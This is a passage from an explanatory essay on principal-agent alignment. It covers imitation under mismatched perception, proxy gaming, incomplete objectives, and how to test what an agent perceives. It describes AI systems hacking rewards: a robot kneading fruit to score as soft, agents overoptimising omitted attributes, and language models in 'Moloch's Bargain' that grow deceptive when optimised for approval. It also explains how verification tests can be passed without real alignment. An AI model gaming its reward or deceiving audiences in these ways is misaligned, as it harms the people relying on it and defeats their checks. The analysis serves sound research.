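Suppose the learner's features cover only cell 3, the middle cell, whose weight is 0. All the reward then lies in blind directions, so ρ = 1. The teacher demonstrates the best policy, and the learner registers only how often it passes through cell 3. The mirror image of that policy, which goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, is the worst possible policy, but it passes through cell 3 equally often. The learner therefore cannot tell which of the two to copy.

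The teacher can reduce the danger by demonstrating a less ambitious policy, such as going to the middle and then alternating between cells 3 and 4. If the learner can choose only deterministic policies, the only other policy that looks the same to it is again the mirror image.

| Teacher demonstrates | Learner copies it | Learner adopts the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, ending in cells 4 and 5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
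| Modest policy, ending in cells 3 and 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The modest demonstration is safer only in the worst case. If the learner is equally likely to adopt either version, both demonstrations average 0, and a teacher who can tolerate the worst case has no reason to prefer the modest one.

In other cases, a demonstration fitted to the learner does raise the average. Suppose the farmer shuts her eyes and harvests by feel, picking the soft fruit and leaving the firm. She now earns only 0.38, but the robot with the gripper can copy her every choice and also earns 0.38, up from 0.24 when it copied her sighted harvest. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state the condition behind this. A student can copy a teacher perfectly if, given what the student observes, nothing else the teacher observes affects the teacher's action. This resembles Shapiro's structural value alignment,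 but it restricts how the teacher chooses rather than how the agent's actions affect the principal. Their method trains the teacher from the start on a representation that retains only the information available to both sides. In their simulated tasks, students taught this way did better than students of unrestricted teachers.

Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) likewise found in *Learner-aware Teaching* that teachers who took into account a learner's mismatched worldview or physical limits got significantly better results than teachers who only demonstrated the optimal policy. Weihs and colleagues found that, in a two-dimensional version of the corridor task, students learned better policies from teachers whose field of view was closest to their own.

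### How well the risk predicts the loss

A teacher can instead extend what the learner sees. When each of the learner's features is a single cell, ρ is the square root of the unseen cells' share of the squared weights. In the five-cell world, the squared weights add up to 2.5. If the learner gains a feature for cell 5, the unseen cells account for 1.5 of this total, and ρ falls from 1 to √(1.5/2.5) = 0.775. Adding a feature for cell 1 as well leaves 0.5 unseen and lowers ρ to 0.447.

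The actual loss falls much faster. Only the best policy visits cell 5 as often as possible, so a learner that sees cells 3 and 5 and matches the best policy's visits to them must copy that policy exactly. It then loses nothing, even though the risk is still 0.775. Letting the learner see cell 1 as well lowers the risk but cannot reduce the loss further.

This learner is also an exception to Proposition 1, because a reward for cell 5 alone makes the best policy look optimal to it. The proof assumes that the attainable totals form a solid shape with a smooth surface. In a finite world, they form a shape with corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many sets of weights.

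Haug and colleagues found similar slack in their experiments. They used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided into 100 blocks of four, with one feature per block and random reward weights. For every number of dimensions from 1 to 100, they drew five random worldviews, and each learner tried to match the feature totals of an optimal policy. The learners' results varied less as the teaching risk fell, as one would expect if ρ limits the possible loss. But many learners performed well, with little variation, even when ρ was fairly high, and the researchers call their bound "overly conservative". High values of ρ are hard to avoid in such a test, because a learner that sees a random half of the 100 dimensions still has a typical risk of √0.5, or about 0.71.

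The discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, also affected the results. When later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones, learners did well despite a high risk. Haug and colleagues explain that a patient learner needs to know of only one good place, however distant, whereas an impatient one has to recognise the nearest good place.

Teaching risk also fails to account for the value of a proxy. Suppose the farmer counts soft ripe, firm ripe, soft unripe and firm unripe fruits separately, and the robot can use its gripper only to count how many fruits in the crate are soft and how many are firm. Then ρ is 0.95, the same as with lidar alone, although the gripper raises the best attainable result from 0 to 0.38. This is because ρ depends on the weights and the blind directions, but not on how often soft fruit is ripe. A principal who ranked sensors by teaching risk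 alone would therefore see no reason to buy the gripper.

The theory also assumes a linear reward. The farmer's reward is not linear if the tenth crate is worth less to her than the first. Computing ρ requires knowing both the true weights and what the learner cannot see. The farmer knows both for her orchard, but a principal whose values are tacit cannot supply the weights. Finally, the bounds apply to learners that match a demonstration. They do not cover an agent that maximises an incomplete objective, which can do unlimited damage to whatever the objective leaves out.

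### Better-informed experts in robotics and language models

Robot designers often train an expert in a simulator, where it can observe the exact state of the world, and then have a robot with ordinary sensors copy it. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies when this works. In its theoretical model, the learner's observation is unreliable with probability δ at each step. If the world changes predictably, successive observations narrow down the true state, and an ideal copy's total loss stays proportional to δ however long the task lasts. If the world changes randomly, old observations become useless, and in the worst case the mismatch between copy and expert grows with δ times the number of steps.

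Their experiments with simulated walking bodies fitted this account. Without random disturbances, students that practised with an expert's corrections trained faster than those using ordinary trial and error, and performed as well or better. As the researchers added noise to the motors, trial and error increasingly outperformed learning from the expert. The best expert to copy in a noisy environment was one that had trained with even more noise. Such an expert tends to act alike in similar states, so confusing two of them does less harm to the student's performance. Predictability doesn't help the fruit picker, because no number of lidar readings will reveal a fruit's colour.

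Developers of language models now use the same arrangement with a single model in both roles. The "teacher" receives a maths problem and its solution, the "student" receives only the problem, and training moves the student's word choices towards the teacher's. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, proved a version of policy averaging for this case. They also showed that the loss that training cannot remove equals the information the teacher's choices carry about the hidden solution, given what the student sees. In the orchard, this loss is 0.97 bits per fruit for a robot with lidar and 0.58 for one with the gripper.

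When these researchers cut off failed attempts part-way and let a small model continue, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. So the teacher's advantage is concentrated where the student cannot reproduce it. In standard training, about 70% of attempts never reached a correct answer. The average gain from standard training fell from 3.05 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.14 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. When Hossain and colleagues trained mostly on successful attempts, the gain stayed between 3.2 and 3.8 points at all three sizes they tested.

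A student may learn nothing from a teacher that performs perfectly on its own. A proof in *PAST* (2026) uses a student that writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. The teacher has seen the student's finished string and recommends its last bit at every position. This strategy always succeeds when the teacher writes the string alone. But the bits the student has written so far don't predict the last one, so the advice at each position averages out to a coin toss, which is how the student was already choosing. With ten bits, the student still succeeds about once in 500 attempts.

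Copying can also make a competent model worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gathered two sets of 800 correct answers from the same model, one written unaided and the other written with the solution in view. The model originally scored 54.79 on AIME24, a competition mathematics test. Training on the unaided answers lowered its score to 51.04, while training on the aided answers lowered it to 20.21.

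The researchers attribute the fall to lost expressions of doubt. In a sample of 100 problems, the unaided model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 180 times per answer, compared with 9 times when it had the solution. A model trained to imitate the aided answers learns to sound as confident without the knowledge that justified the confidence, and it checks its work less. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues penalised the same words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Performance fell again, but by less, which suggests that the loss of doubt is part of the cause but perhaps not all of it. On a chemistry dataset with only six main types of problem, the same kind of training had made answers shorter and more accurate, presumably because expressing doubt is less useful when the problems are familiar.

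In all these cases the expert at least sees what the learner misses. Sometimes a hidden factor also affects the learner's own readings, which can then mislead it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes an ant-like robot that learns to cross a maze by copying an expert. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The learner has only a compass, and wind both disturbs the compass and pushes the robot around. During training, the learner may associate an east reading with the expert turning right, without detecting that a gust caused both, so when the wind changes, the robot turns into walls.

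*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes factors that only the expert sees from factors that neither the expert nor the learner sees. If the learner can infer the first kind from the history of the task, the term for them disappears from the paper's bound on the loss. The remaining error can still grow with the square of the number of steps.

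In the experiments by Tagor and colleagues, methods that ignored hidden causes almost never completed the mazes and similar tasks. Their own methods, which use a diagram of causes and effects to decide which readings the learner may rely on, averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate. In the ant's case, the diagram rules out the compass. An agent that learns by copying may do better without an extra sensor. An agent that knows the odds and the payoffs never does worse with one, because it can ignore the readings.

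## What goes wrong when the agent pursues a proxy?

The gripper that feels softness raises the picker's performance from 0 to 0.38 per fruit, because soft fruit in this orchard is usually ripe. Suppose the robot can also soften a firm fruit by kneading it for a few seconds, without changing its ripeness or its worth to the farmer. Her assessments gave a soft fruit in the crate a reward of 0.613 and did not cover kneading. A robot that learns by trial and error may well discover that kneaded fruit counts as soft, and its best policy is then to knead and pick every fruit.

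| Policy | Reward the robot records, per fruit | Value to the farmer, per fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Picks only fruit that is already soft | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Softens everything and picks it | 0.613 | −0.20 |

The robot's reward rises by more than half, but the farmer's result returns to what it was with a blind robot ordered to pick everything.

Kneading breaks the condition for structural value alignment, P(y | x, d) = P(y | x), where *x* is "soft, in the crate". If the robot picks only fruit it finds soft, 540 of every 620 soft fruits in the crate are ripe, or 87%. If it kneads the fruit first, only 600 of every 1,000 are ripe, or 60%. The chance that a soft fruit is ripe now depends on what the robot did, so the guarantee no longer holds. Here the robot itself changes the link between softness and ripeness, whereas the season changed it when the farmer sent the robot out too early in the year.

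Including the robot's actions in *x* restores the condition. The farmer goes round with the robot again and assesses "soft at first touch" separately from "soft after kneading". A fruit that is soft at first touch is still worth 0.613. A fruit that was firm until the robot kneaded it is worth −1.526, like any other firm fruit, and a fruit that the robot kneaded without feeling it first is worth −0.20 on average. A robot rewarded with these values gains nothing by kneading and earns 0.38 again.

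The repair works for kneading because someone anticipated it. The robot might also leave firm fruit in the sun, or press on its own sensor. The farmer cannot just forbid it to make fruit softer, because one way to do that is to come back a week later, when more of the fruit is ripe. Recording every action covers all these cases in principle, but requires the enormous number of assessments described earlier.

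*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly. The repaired reward is partly deontological, since it takes account of how a fruit became soft. The paper points out that scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. The repaired reward loses some of this advantage, because the more a reward depends on methods that people have already assessed, the less room it leaves for methods nobody has thought of.

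Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term overoptimization for behaviour that scores well on the stated objective and badly on the true one. He traces the idea to Goodhart and Campbell, who saw people game the measures that governments used to set policy. Those people often knew what the measure was for, but the kneading robot has no variable for ripeness, and its sensors cannot distinguish a good harvest from a crate of softened green fruit.

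### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Doctors made a similar mistake with patients in the 1980s. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, and those who do have a higher risk of sudden death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism, in which an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation and the heart quivers instead of pumping. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

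The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave patients one of three drugs and used a portable heart monitor to check whether their extra beats subsided. The beats subsided in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded well, as measured by the proxy.

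Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Extra heartbeats had predicted death in untreated patients. Once a drug had reduced the extra beats, a low count no longer indicated the same lower risk of death. Prentice's criterion for surrogate endpoints guards against this failure. The investigators found the problem because they counted deaths and had a placebo group for comparison. Watching the heart monitor more closely would not have revealed it.

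In a smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, the proxy improved even though more patients died on the drug than on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Yet among the survivors whose hearts the researchers could record, severe arrhythmias appeared in 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was an effective anti-arrhythmic, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

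The trial doesn't prove that suppressing extra beats is always harmful. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended its findings to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there is no direct evidence. But the investigators later got a similar result with the third drug, moricizine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that their trial of it against placebo also ended early because more patients died on the drug, although it had suppressed their extra beats.

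### Objectives that leave something out

The farmer values softness only as a sign of ripeness. In other cases the agent pursues something the principal does want and measures it correctly, but does harm by neglecting everything else. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, such as a platform's advertising revenue and the well-being of its users. The principal's utility *U* increases with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states *s* are possible, and *C* also increases with every attribute, so all the attributes draw on shared resources. Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible value *b*ᵢ. The agent's objective includes only *J* < *L* of the attributes, and the agent keeps improving that objective for as long as it can.

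They prove (Theorem 1) that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher.

The following example shows when this outcome is bad and when it is not. Suppose an agent can shift a platform's resources from well-being to revenue, one unit at a time. The first unit of revenue gained is worth 8 to the principal, and each further unit is worth half as much as the one before. The first unit of well-being lost is worth 1 to her, and each further unit is worth twice as much as the one before.

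| Units shifted | Total gain from revenue | Total loss of well-being | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 31 | −15.5 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 1,023 | −1,007 |

The agent is useful at first because the principal starts with less revenue than she wants. If its objective contains only revenue, it will keep increasing revenue past the level that is best for her, and her loss has no limit.

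Theorem 2 gives conditions under which this must happen. For every level of utility *u*, the states that are both possible and worth at least *u* must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough, and the agent's objective must be continuous and increase with each attribute it contains. Under these conditions, an agent that fully optimises any fixed, incomplete objective eventually reduces the principal's utility below *u*, however low *u* is.

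The proof considers all the states worth at least *u* and takes the one that scores highest on the agent's objective. Compactness guarantees that this state exists. Any state with a higher score must be worth less than *u*. The agent can still raise its score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute, so a thorough optimiser will exceed that score and end up in a state worth less than *u*. The argument doesn't depend on which algorithm the agent uses.

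The prediction of unlimited loss fails if the conditions do not hold. Suppose that well-being in the example can fall by only three units, perhaps because users then close their accounts. The agent stops there, with a net gain of 7. If revenue and well-being did not compete for resources, the agent would have no reason to reduce well-being. And if each unit of revenue were always worth 8 and each unit of well-being always worth 1, more optimisation would always be better.

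Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system that has four attributes: revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The principal's utility is the sum of all four attributes, but the system's objective includes only the first two. If these start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, utility begins at 16, rises to 20 when all four reach 5, and then falls to 14.1, only 1.9 below where it began, as diversity and well-being drop to 0. The decline ends there because a negative number also has a positive square, so pushing either attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

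A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* complained that the paper relied heavily on the assumption that everything increases with every attribute. The reviewer paraphrased Theorem 2 as nearly the claim that going arbitrarily far does arbitrary harm unless one can go arbitrarily far without that harm. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the theorem is still useful because it shows that a principal should check whether the omitted attributes share resources with the measured ones, and how far the omitted ones can fall.

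An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an intermediate state, valuable only as a means, to reach its goal. Suppose the goal earns 100 points, but the agent must then wait about a thousand steps before trying again. If the designer mistakenly awards 5 points for each step spent in the intermediate state, the agent does best by staying there for ever, since pursuing the goal would average only roughly 0.1 points per step. A small error in the reward is therefore enough to make the agent stop pursuing the goal.

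### Why weak incentives can be best

Employers faced the same problem long before machine learning. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that many employment contracts pay a fixed wage, even when good measures of output exist, because most jobs involve several tasks and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. They cite the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

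In the model, an agent divides effort among tasks and bears a personal cost for it. The principal pays a base wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. Suppose that only the first of two tasks can be measured. If the measure is exact, or the agent does not mind risk, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

*B*₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the agent's cost function and is how much the agent reduces effort on the unmeasured task for each extra unit of effort on the measured one.

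Suppose an extra hour of drill on tested skills is worth 10 to a school and an extra hour on creative thinking is worth 12. If each extra hour of drill displaces half an hour of creative work, the best bonus for drill is 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4 per hour. A school that paid the full 10 would get more drill than it wants. If each hour of drill displaced more than about 50 minutes of creative work, the school would do best to pay no bonus, or even to charge for drill. Noise in the measure lowers the best bonus further when teachers dislike risk.

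When an agent doesn't care how it divides its time between two tasks, even a small bonus for the measured task moves all its effort there. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to builders who remodel homes. The owner can measure whether they finish on time, but not their courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Commercial construction contracts often do include such bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality.

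They also suggest giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and giving another person the rest. Similarly, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales but also own the long-term value of the business, whereas managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that focusing only on improving an AI system's measurable performance may damage what nobody measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) likewise applies the multitask model to AI, and considers the structure of the performance measure unusually transparent in that setting.

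The model's diagnosis applies to robots more easily than its remedy, a fixed wage. The wage works in the model because people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. A reward-maximising robot has no reason to pick good fruit if its reward is the same whatever it does. Halving every reward would not make it pursue reward half as hard either, because a kneaded fruit at 0.307 still beats an unpicked one at 0. To weaken a machine's pursuit of the proxy, the principal has to limit what the machine can do or how far it searches.

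### Language models that compete for approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested what happens when a language model's success depends on an audience that cannot tell whether the model is being truthful. The study optimised models to win customers, votes or attention in simulated sales, elections and social media. The models became modestly better at winning, but deceptive claims, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour increased disproportionately, even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. In a human evaluation, the gains in persuasiveness carried over to real audiences.

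In one example, a news article reported that at least 78 people had died, and the optimised model's post put the toll at 80. Few readers would notice the difference, so a score based on their reactions could hardly penalise it. The model had the correct number, so the gap was in what the reward measured, as it was for the "airport driver". The instruction to be truthful was at least a partial attempt to fill that gap, but it was evidently too weak to offset the training.

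These results come from simulated competition, checked by one human evaluation, so they do not establish how much deception a real market would produce. But they do support the multitask model's central prediction, because the models improved at the measured task partly at the expense of an unmeasured quality.

### Side effects

So far the neglected feature has been part of the task, such as the ripeness of fruit or the truth of news. A side effect is harm to something outside the task. Suppose that birds nest in the farmer's trees and she wants the robot to leave them in peace. She assessed only the fruit, so the robot could knock down every nest and still record 0.38 per fruit. Unlike the kneading robot's score, this one would be accurate about the harvest, and inspecting the crates would not reveal the damage to the nests.

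Saisubramanian (2024), in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, gives the example of a household robot that cleans the floor well but sprays water on the power sockets. An evaluation based only on how clean the floor is would give it a perfect score. Such side effects are often discovered only after deployment, when users complain. Her methods collect these complaints, build a model that predicts similar harm elsewhere, and change the robot's plans with little loss of performance on its main task. This approach suits harms that are not catastrophic, since someone has to suffer them first. The robot may also cause new harms when it moves to a new area.

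Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot whose reward counts only the boxes it moves and ignores a vase in its path. An employer usually doesn't have to write "do not break the vase" for a human worker, because people fill the gaps in their contracts with terms that culture and law supply. But common sense alone will not protect what an agent cannot perceive. A robot with a camera and the right reward can avoid the vase. The lidar picker would have to tell a nest from a clump of twigs of the same shape, and even a conscientious human picker working in the dark might put a hand through the nest.

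### Remedies and their weaknesses

One remedy is to use several proxies, so that an agent cannot score well by exploiting just one. Suppose the farmer adds a scent sensor that is as accurate as the gripper, with independent errors. Ripe fruit smells sweet with probability 0.9 and unripe fruit with probability 0.2. The robot then does best to pick only fruit that is both soft and sweet-smelling. For every thousand fruits on the trees, it picks 486 ripe and 16 unripe, and the farmer gets an average of 0.454 per fruit on the trees. If the robot learns to soften fruit by kneading it, it picks all the sweet-smelling fruit, which is 540 ripe and 80 unripe. The farmer still gets 0.38, so the second proxy prevents most of the damage from kneading.

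The protection fails if one action can affect both proxies. For example, warming a fruit might make it both soft and fragrant. Each soft, fragrant fruit earns a reward of 454/502 = 0.904, because that combination used to be very strong evidence of ripeness. A robot that warms and picks everything records 0.904 per fruit while the farmer gets −0.20, so the extra sensor has made the false reading more convincing. Developers of language models have tried a similar precaution by combining several reward models, which are networks trained to predict human judgements. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that such ensembles reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, but do not eliminate it.

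Another option is to limit how well the agent can optimise. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective tends towards catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. They give the example of a coding agent for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as well as its human managers can run it, and if it acts at random, nobody is likely to accept its changes, so it would have to be competent to do serious harm. They also show that the right limit on capability prevents catastrophe and produces something valuable. In the farmer's case, a gripper too weak to knead would be such a limit.

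The right limit is hard to find. In the example of revenue and well-being, the principal gains 9 if the agent stops after two units and loses 15.5 if it stops after five. Revenue rises throughout, so the agent can't tell from its own score when to stop.

Developers often limit a language model by penalising it for departing from the behaviour it had before the training. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to the same outputs. Rare departures can incur only a small penalty, yet they can raise the average reward substantially if the reward has extreme errors. If one fruit in a thousand triggers a sensor fault that records a reward of 10,000, a robot can add 10 to its average reward by seeking out that fault while treating the other 999 fruits as before. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Kwa,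 Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who concluded that the penalty does not solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough to ignore.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two further remedies. In the first, the principal periodically corrects the objective to include whichever attributes matter most to her at the time. In the revenue example, she would let the agent raise revenue for two units and then have it stop or work on well-being. Their Theorem 3 guarantees that a small enough step then increases her utility if the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes from an omitted attribute only what it needs to raise an included one. Without that assumption, the agent might destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue before the first correction, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

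The principal must also intervene faster than the agent can do damage and know what she is losing. Another NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* objected that choosing the right attributes at each step requires knowing the true utility function, which a principal could then simply give to the agent. The objection is too strong if she can judge each situation on sight, as the farmer judges fruit, but it holds for harms that take time to appear. Doctors who prescribed encainide could check a patient's heartbeat every week and see no sign of the drug's harm.

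The other remedy is to limit the agent's impact by requiring it to keep every omitted attribute at its present level. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain for the principal. In the model, combining this limit with periodic correction leads to the best possible state. But an agent can hardly hold an attribute steady if it does not perceive it, except by doing less of everything. Some omitted attributes also ought to change. The same reviewer noted that if a tree is growing and its height is not part of the objective, the agent will have to keep cutting it back.

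## How can the principal find out what the agent does not perceive?

A principal often doesn't know what her agent is missing, and until she does, she can't fit a colour sensor or look for a proxy. A robot that picks everything looks competent in an orchard where most of the fruit is ripe, and a robot that picks nothing might be colour-blind, broken or waiting for an order. She can test her robot, but what she learns depends on which cases she chooses.

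### Matched pairs

The most direct test is to give the agent two cases that differ only in the valued feature. The farmer finds two fruits of the same size, shape and firmness, one ripe and one unripe, and watches what the robot does with each. If it sees colour and shares her payoffs, it should pick the ripe fruit and leave the other. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) similarly uses pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, so that researchers can trace a changed answer to that attribute.

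If the robot treats both fruits alike, it may be blind to colour, but there are other explanations. Its reward may ignore colour, as it would if its designers had paid it by the fruit. Or the choice may have been a tie. Suppose the ripe fruit hangs so high that the time needed to reach it costs the farmer exactly what the fruit is worth. Picking it and leaving it are then equally good, and a robot with perfect colour vision may leave both fruits. Further tests can separate these explanations:

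| Why the robot treated both fruits alike | New pair, within easy reach | New reward for sorting fruit by colour | Original pair, with the farmer naming the colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot see colour | Still treats them alike | Cannot sort them | Still may leave both if the ripe one is too high; otherwise picks the ripe one |
| Its reward ignores colour | Still treats them alike | Sorts them | Still treats them alike |
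| The choice was a tie | Picks only the ripe one | Sorts them | May still leave both |

A robot might also fail to sort the fruit because it never learned the new task. The farmer can check this by telling the robot the colours of two fruits within easy reach. If it then chooses correctly, it must have a suitable reward and the skill to act on it. If she can inspect the robot's internals, she can also train a classifier to look for colour there, as Li, Dong and Vesal did for pain in recorded voices. Finding colour would show that the robot receives colour information, but not that it uses it.

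A correct choice can mislead too. The robot that learned to pick six fruits in ten at random will pick the ripe fruit and leave the unripe one in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs. It would get five pairs in a row right less than once in a thousand attempts, so a few repetitions are enough to show that it is choosing at random. Repetition doesn't help if the farmer ignores firmness when she pairs the fruits. If she takes any ripe fruit and any unripe one, the robot with the gripper gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs right without seeing colour, but it gets none right when both fruits are equally firm. Pairs that aren't matched for firmness don't test the robot's colour vision, though they do help the farmer judge how well it will work in her orchard, where ripe fruit is usually softer.

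How the answers are scored also matters. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) pairs two yes-or-no questions about one image, such as whether it contains a white drape and whether it contains a purple one, and counts the pair as correct only if both answers are correct. A model that always answers "yes" therefore gets no pairs right, even though it answers half the questions correctly.

### How much random testing can establish

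The farmer can build a matched pair only for a feature she has thought of. Random tests can reveal a feature nobody thought of, but they need many cases if it seldom matters. If it matters in a share *p* of cases, the chance of meeting at least one such case in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, she needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| How often the feature matters | Random tests for a 95% chance of meeting it |
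|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 29 |
| 1% of cases | 299 |
| 0.1% of cases | 2,995 |

The farmer needs roughly 3/*p* tests to have a 95% chance of seeing an error, where *p* is the fraction of cases in which the feature matters. This assumes that the agent errs in all of those cases. If it chooses at random in them and errs half the time, a feature that matters in 1% of cases produces an error in only 0.5%, and the farmer needs 598 tests. In an orchard where 99% of the fruit is ripe, she could avoid running so many tests by handing the robot one unripe fruit.

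Suppose the robot makes no errors in 299 random tests. If its true error rate were 1% or more, this would happen at most 5% of the time, so she has fairly good evidence that the rate is lower, though it may not be zero. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the robot is sound, because that chance also depends on how common the fault was to begin with. If half of all such robots err on 1% of fruit and the rest never err, a clean run lowers the chance that hers is faulty from 50% to about 5%. If 19 in 20 are faulty, the chance after a clean run is still 48%.

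The calculation also requires the run to resemble the work, so it does not apply if she took all 299 fruits from one sunny tree, or tested in high season and deployed in spring. Whether an error rate below 1% is good enough depends on the harm each error does. Wrongly picking one fruit in a hundred loses the farmer 0.02 per fruit, whereas failing to pull over for one ambulance could kill someone.

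### Certifying a reward with a few questions

A tester needs far fewer cases if she knows something about how the agent chooses. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a "driver's test", a short set of questions that would certify any robot of a given kind. They call a robot aligned to within ε if, from every state, its behaviour earns at most ε less than the best possible behaviour, as measured by the person's own reward, with ε equal to 0 for exact alignment.

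They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it maximises some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. Let *w*′ be the robot's weights. For a state *s*, an action *a* that is best for the person and an action *b* that is not, let Φ(s, a) and Φ(s, b) list how much of each feature will follow if the robot continues with the person's best policy afterwards. The robot passes if

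w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

for every such combination. Each inequality rules out half of the possible weights, and any weights that satisfy all of them lead to behaviour that is best for the person. Many of the inequalities are redundant, so a program can discard them and turn the rest into questions. The inequalities have to be strict because a robot that values nothing would satisfy them all with an equals sign, and it might do anything.

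For a picker with colour vision, the features are the numbers of ripe and unripe fruit in the crate. The farmer needs to ask only two questions: whether the robot prefers picking a ripe fruit to leaving it, and whether it prefers leaving an unripe fruit to picking it. If both answers are yes, the robot has a positive weight for ripe fruit and a negative one for unripe fruit, and will harvest exactly as she would. She doesn't have to learn the weights themselves. Brown and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot crosses an island towards a goal worth 50, losing 1 for each ordinary cell it visits and 50 for each water cell. Two questions are enough to check any robot there: whether it would rather reach the goal than wander over more ordinary cells, and whether it prefers ordinary cells to water.

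The certificate fails if the robot and the person do not share the features. Suppose a robot's weights are 5 for ripe fruit and −0.1 for unripe fruit. It answers both questions correctly when the farmer puts them in words, and it would harvest perfectly if it could see colour, but at work it can only feel the fruit with its gripper. Even a firm fruit has a 16% chance of being ripe, so the robot values it at 5 × 0.16 − 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.7. It therefore picks everything and loses the farmer 0.20 per fruit. A robot with her own weights of 1 and −2 would pick only the soft fruit and earn her 0.38. Both robots pass the test because it covers only choices between fruits whose colour is known, and when colour is uncertain, the size of the weights matters as well as their sign.

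Testing with real fruit can also go wrong if the farmer uses a soft ripe fruit and a firm unripe one. The robot with the gripper passes, and then makes 140 mistakes in a thousand. She would need to ask about soft unripe fruit and firm ripe fruit too, and she will think of that only if she already suspects that the robot is judging ripeness by touch.

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the robot share the same features. They argue that a neural network can learn complex features, that robots can sometimes detect when their features do not explain what a person wants, and that an approximate match may still produce a useful test. Their results on this last point are mixed. In a driving simulator, they built tests from a simulated person's preferences, and the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, one of them with only six questions selected from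 100 recorded preferences. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test with 72% accuracy.

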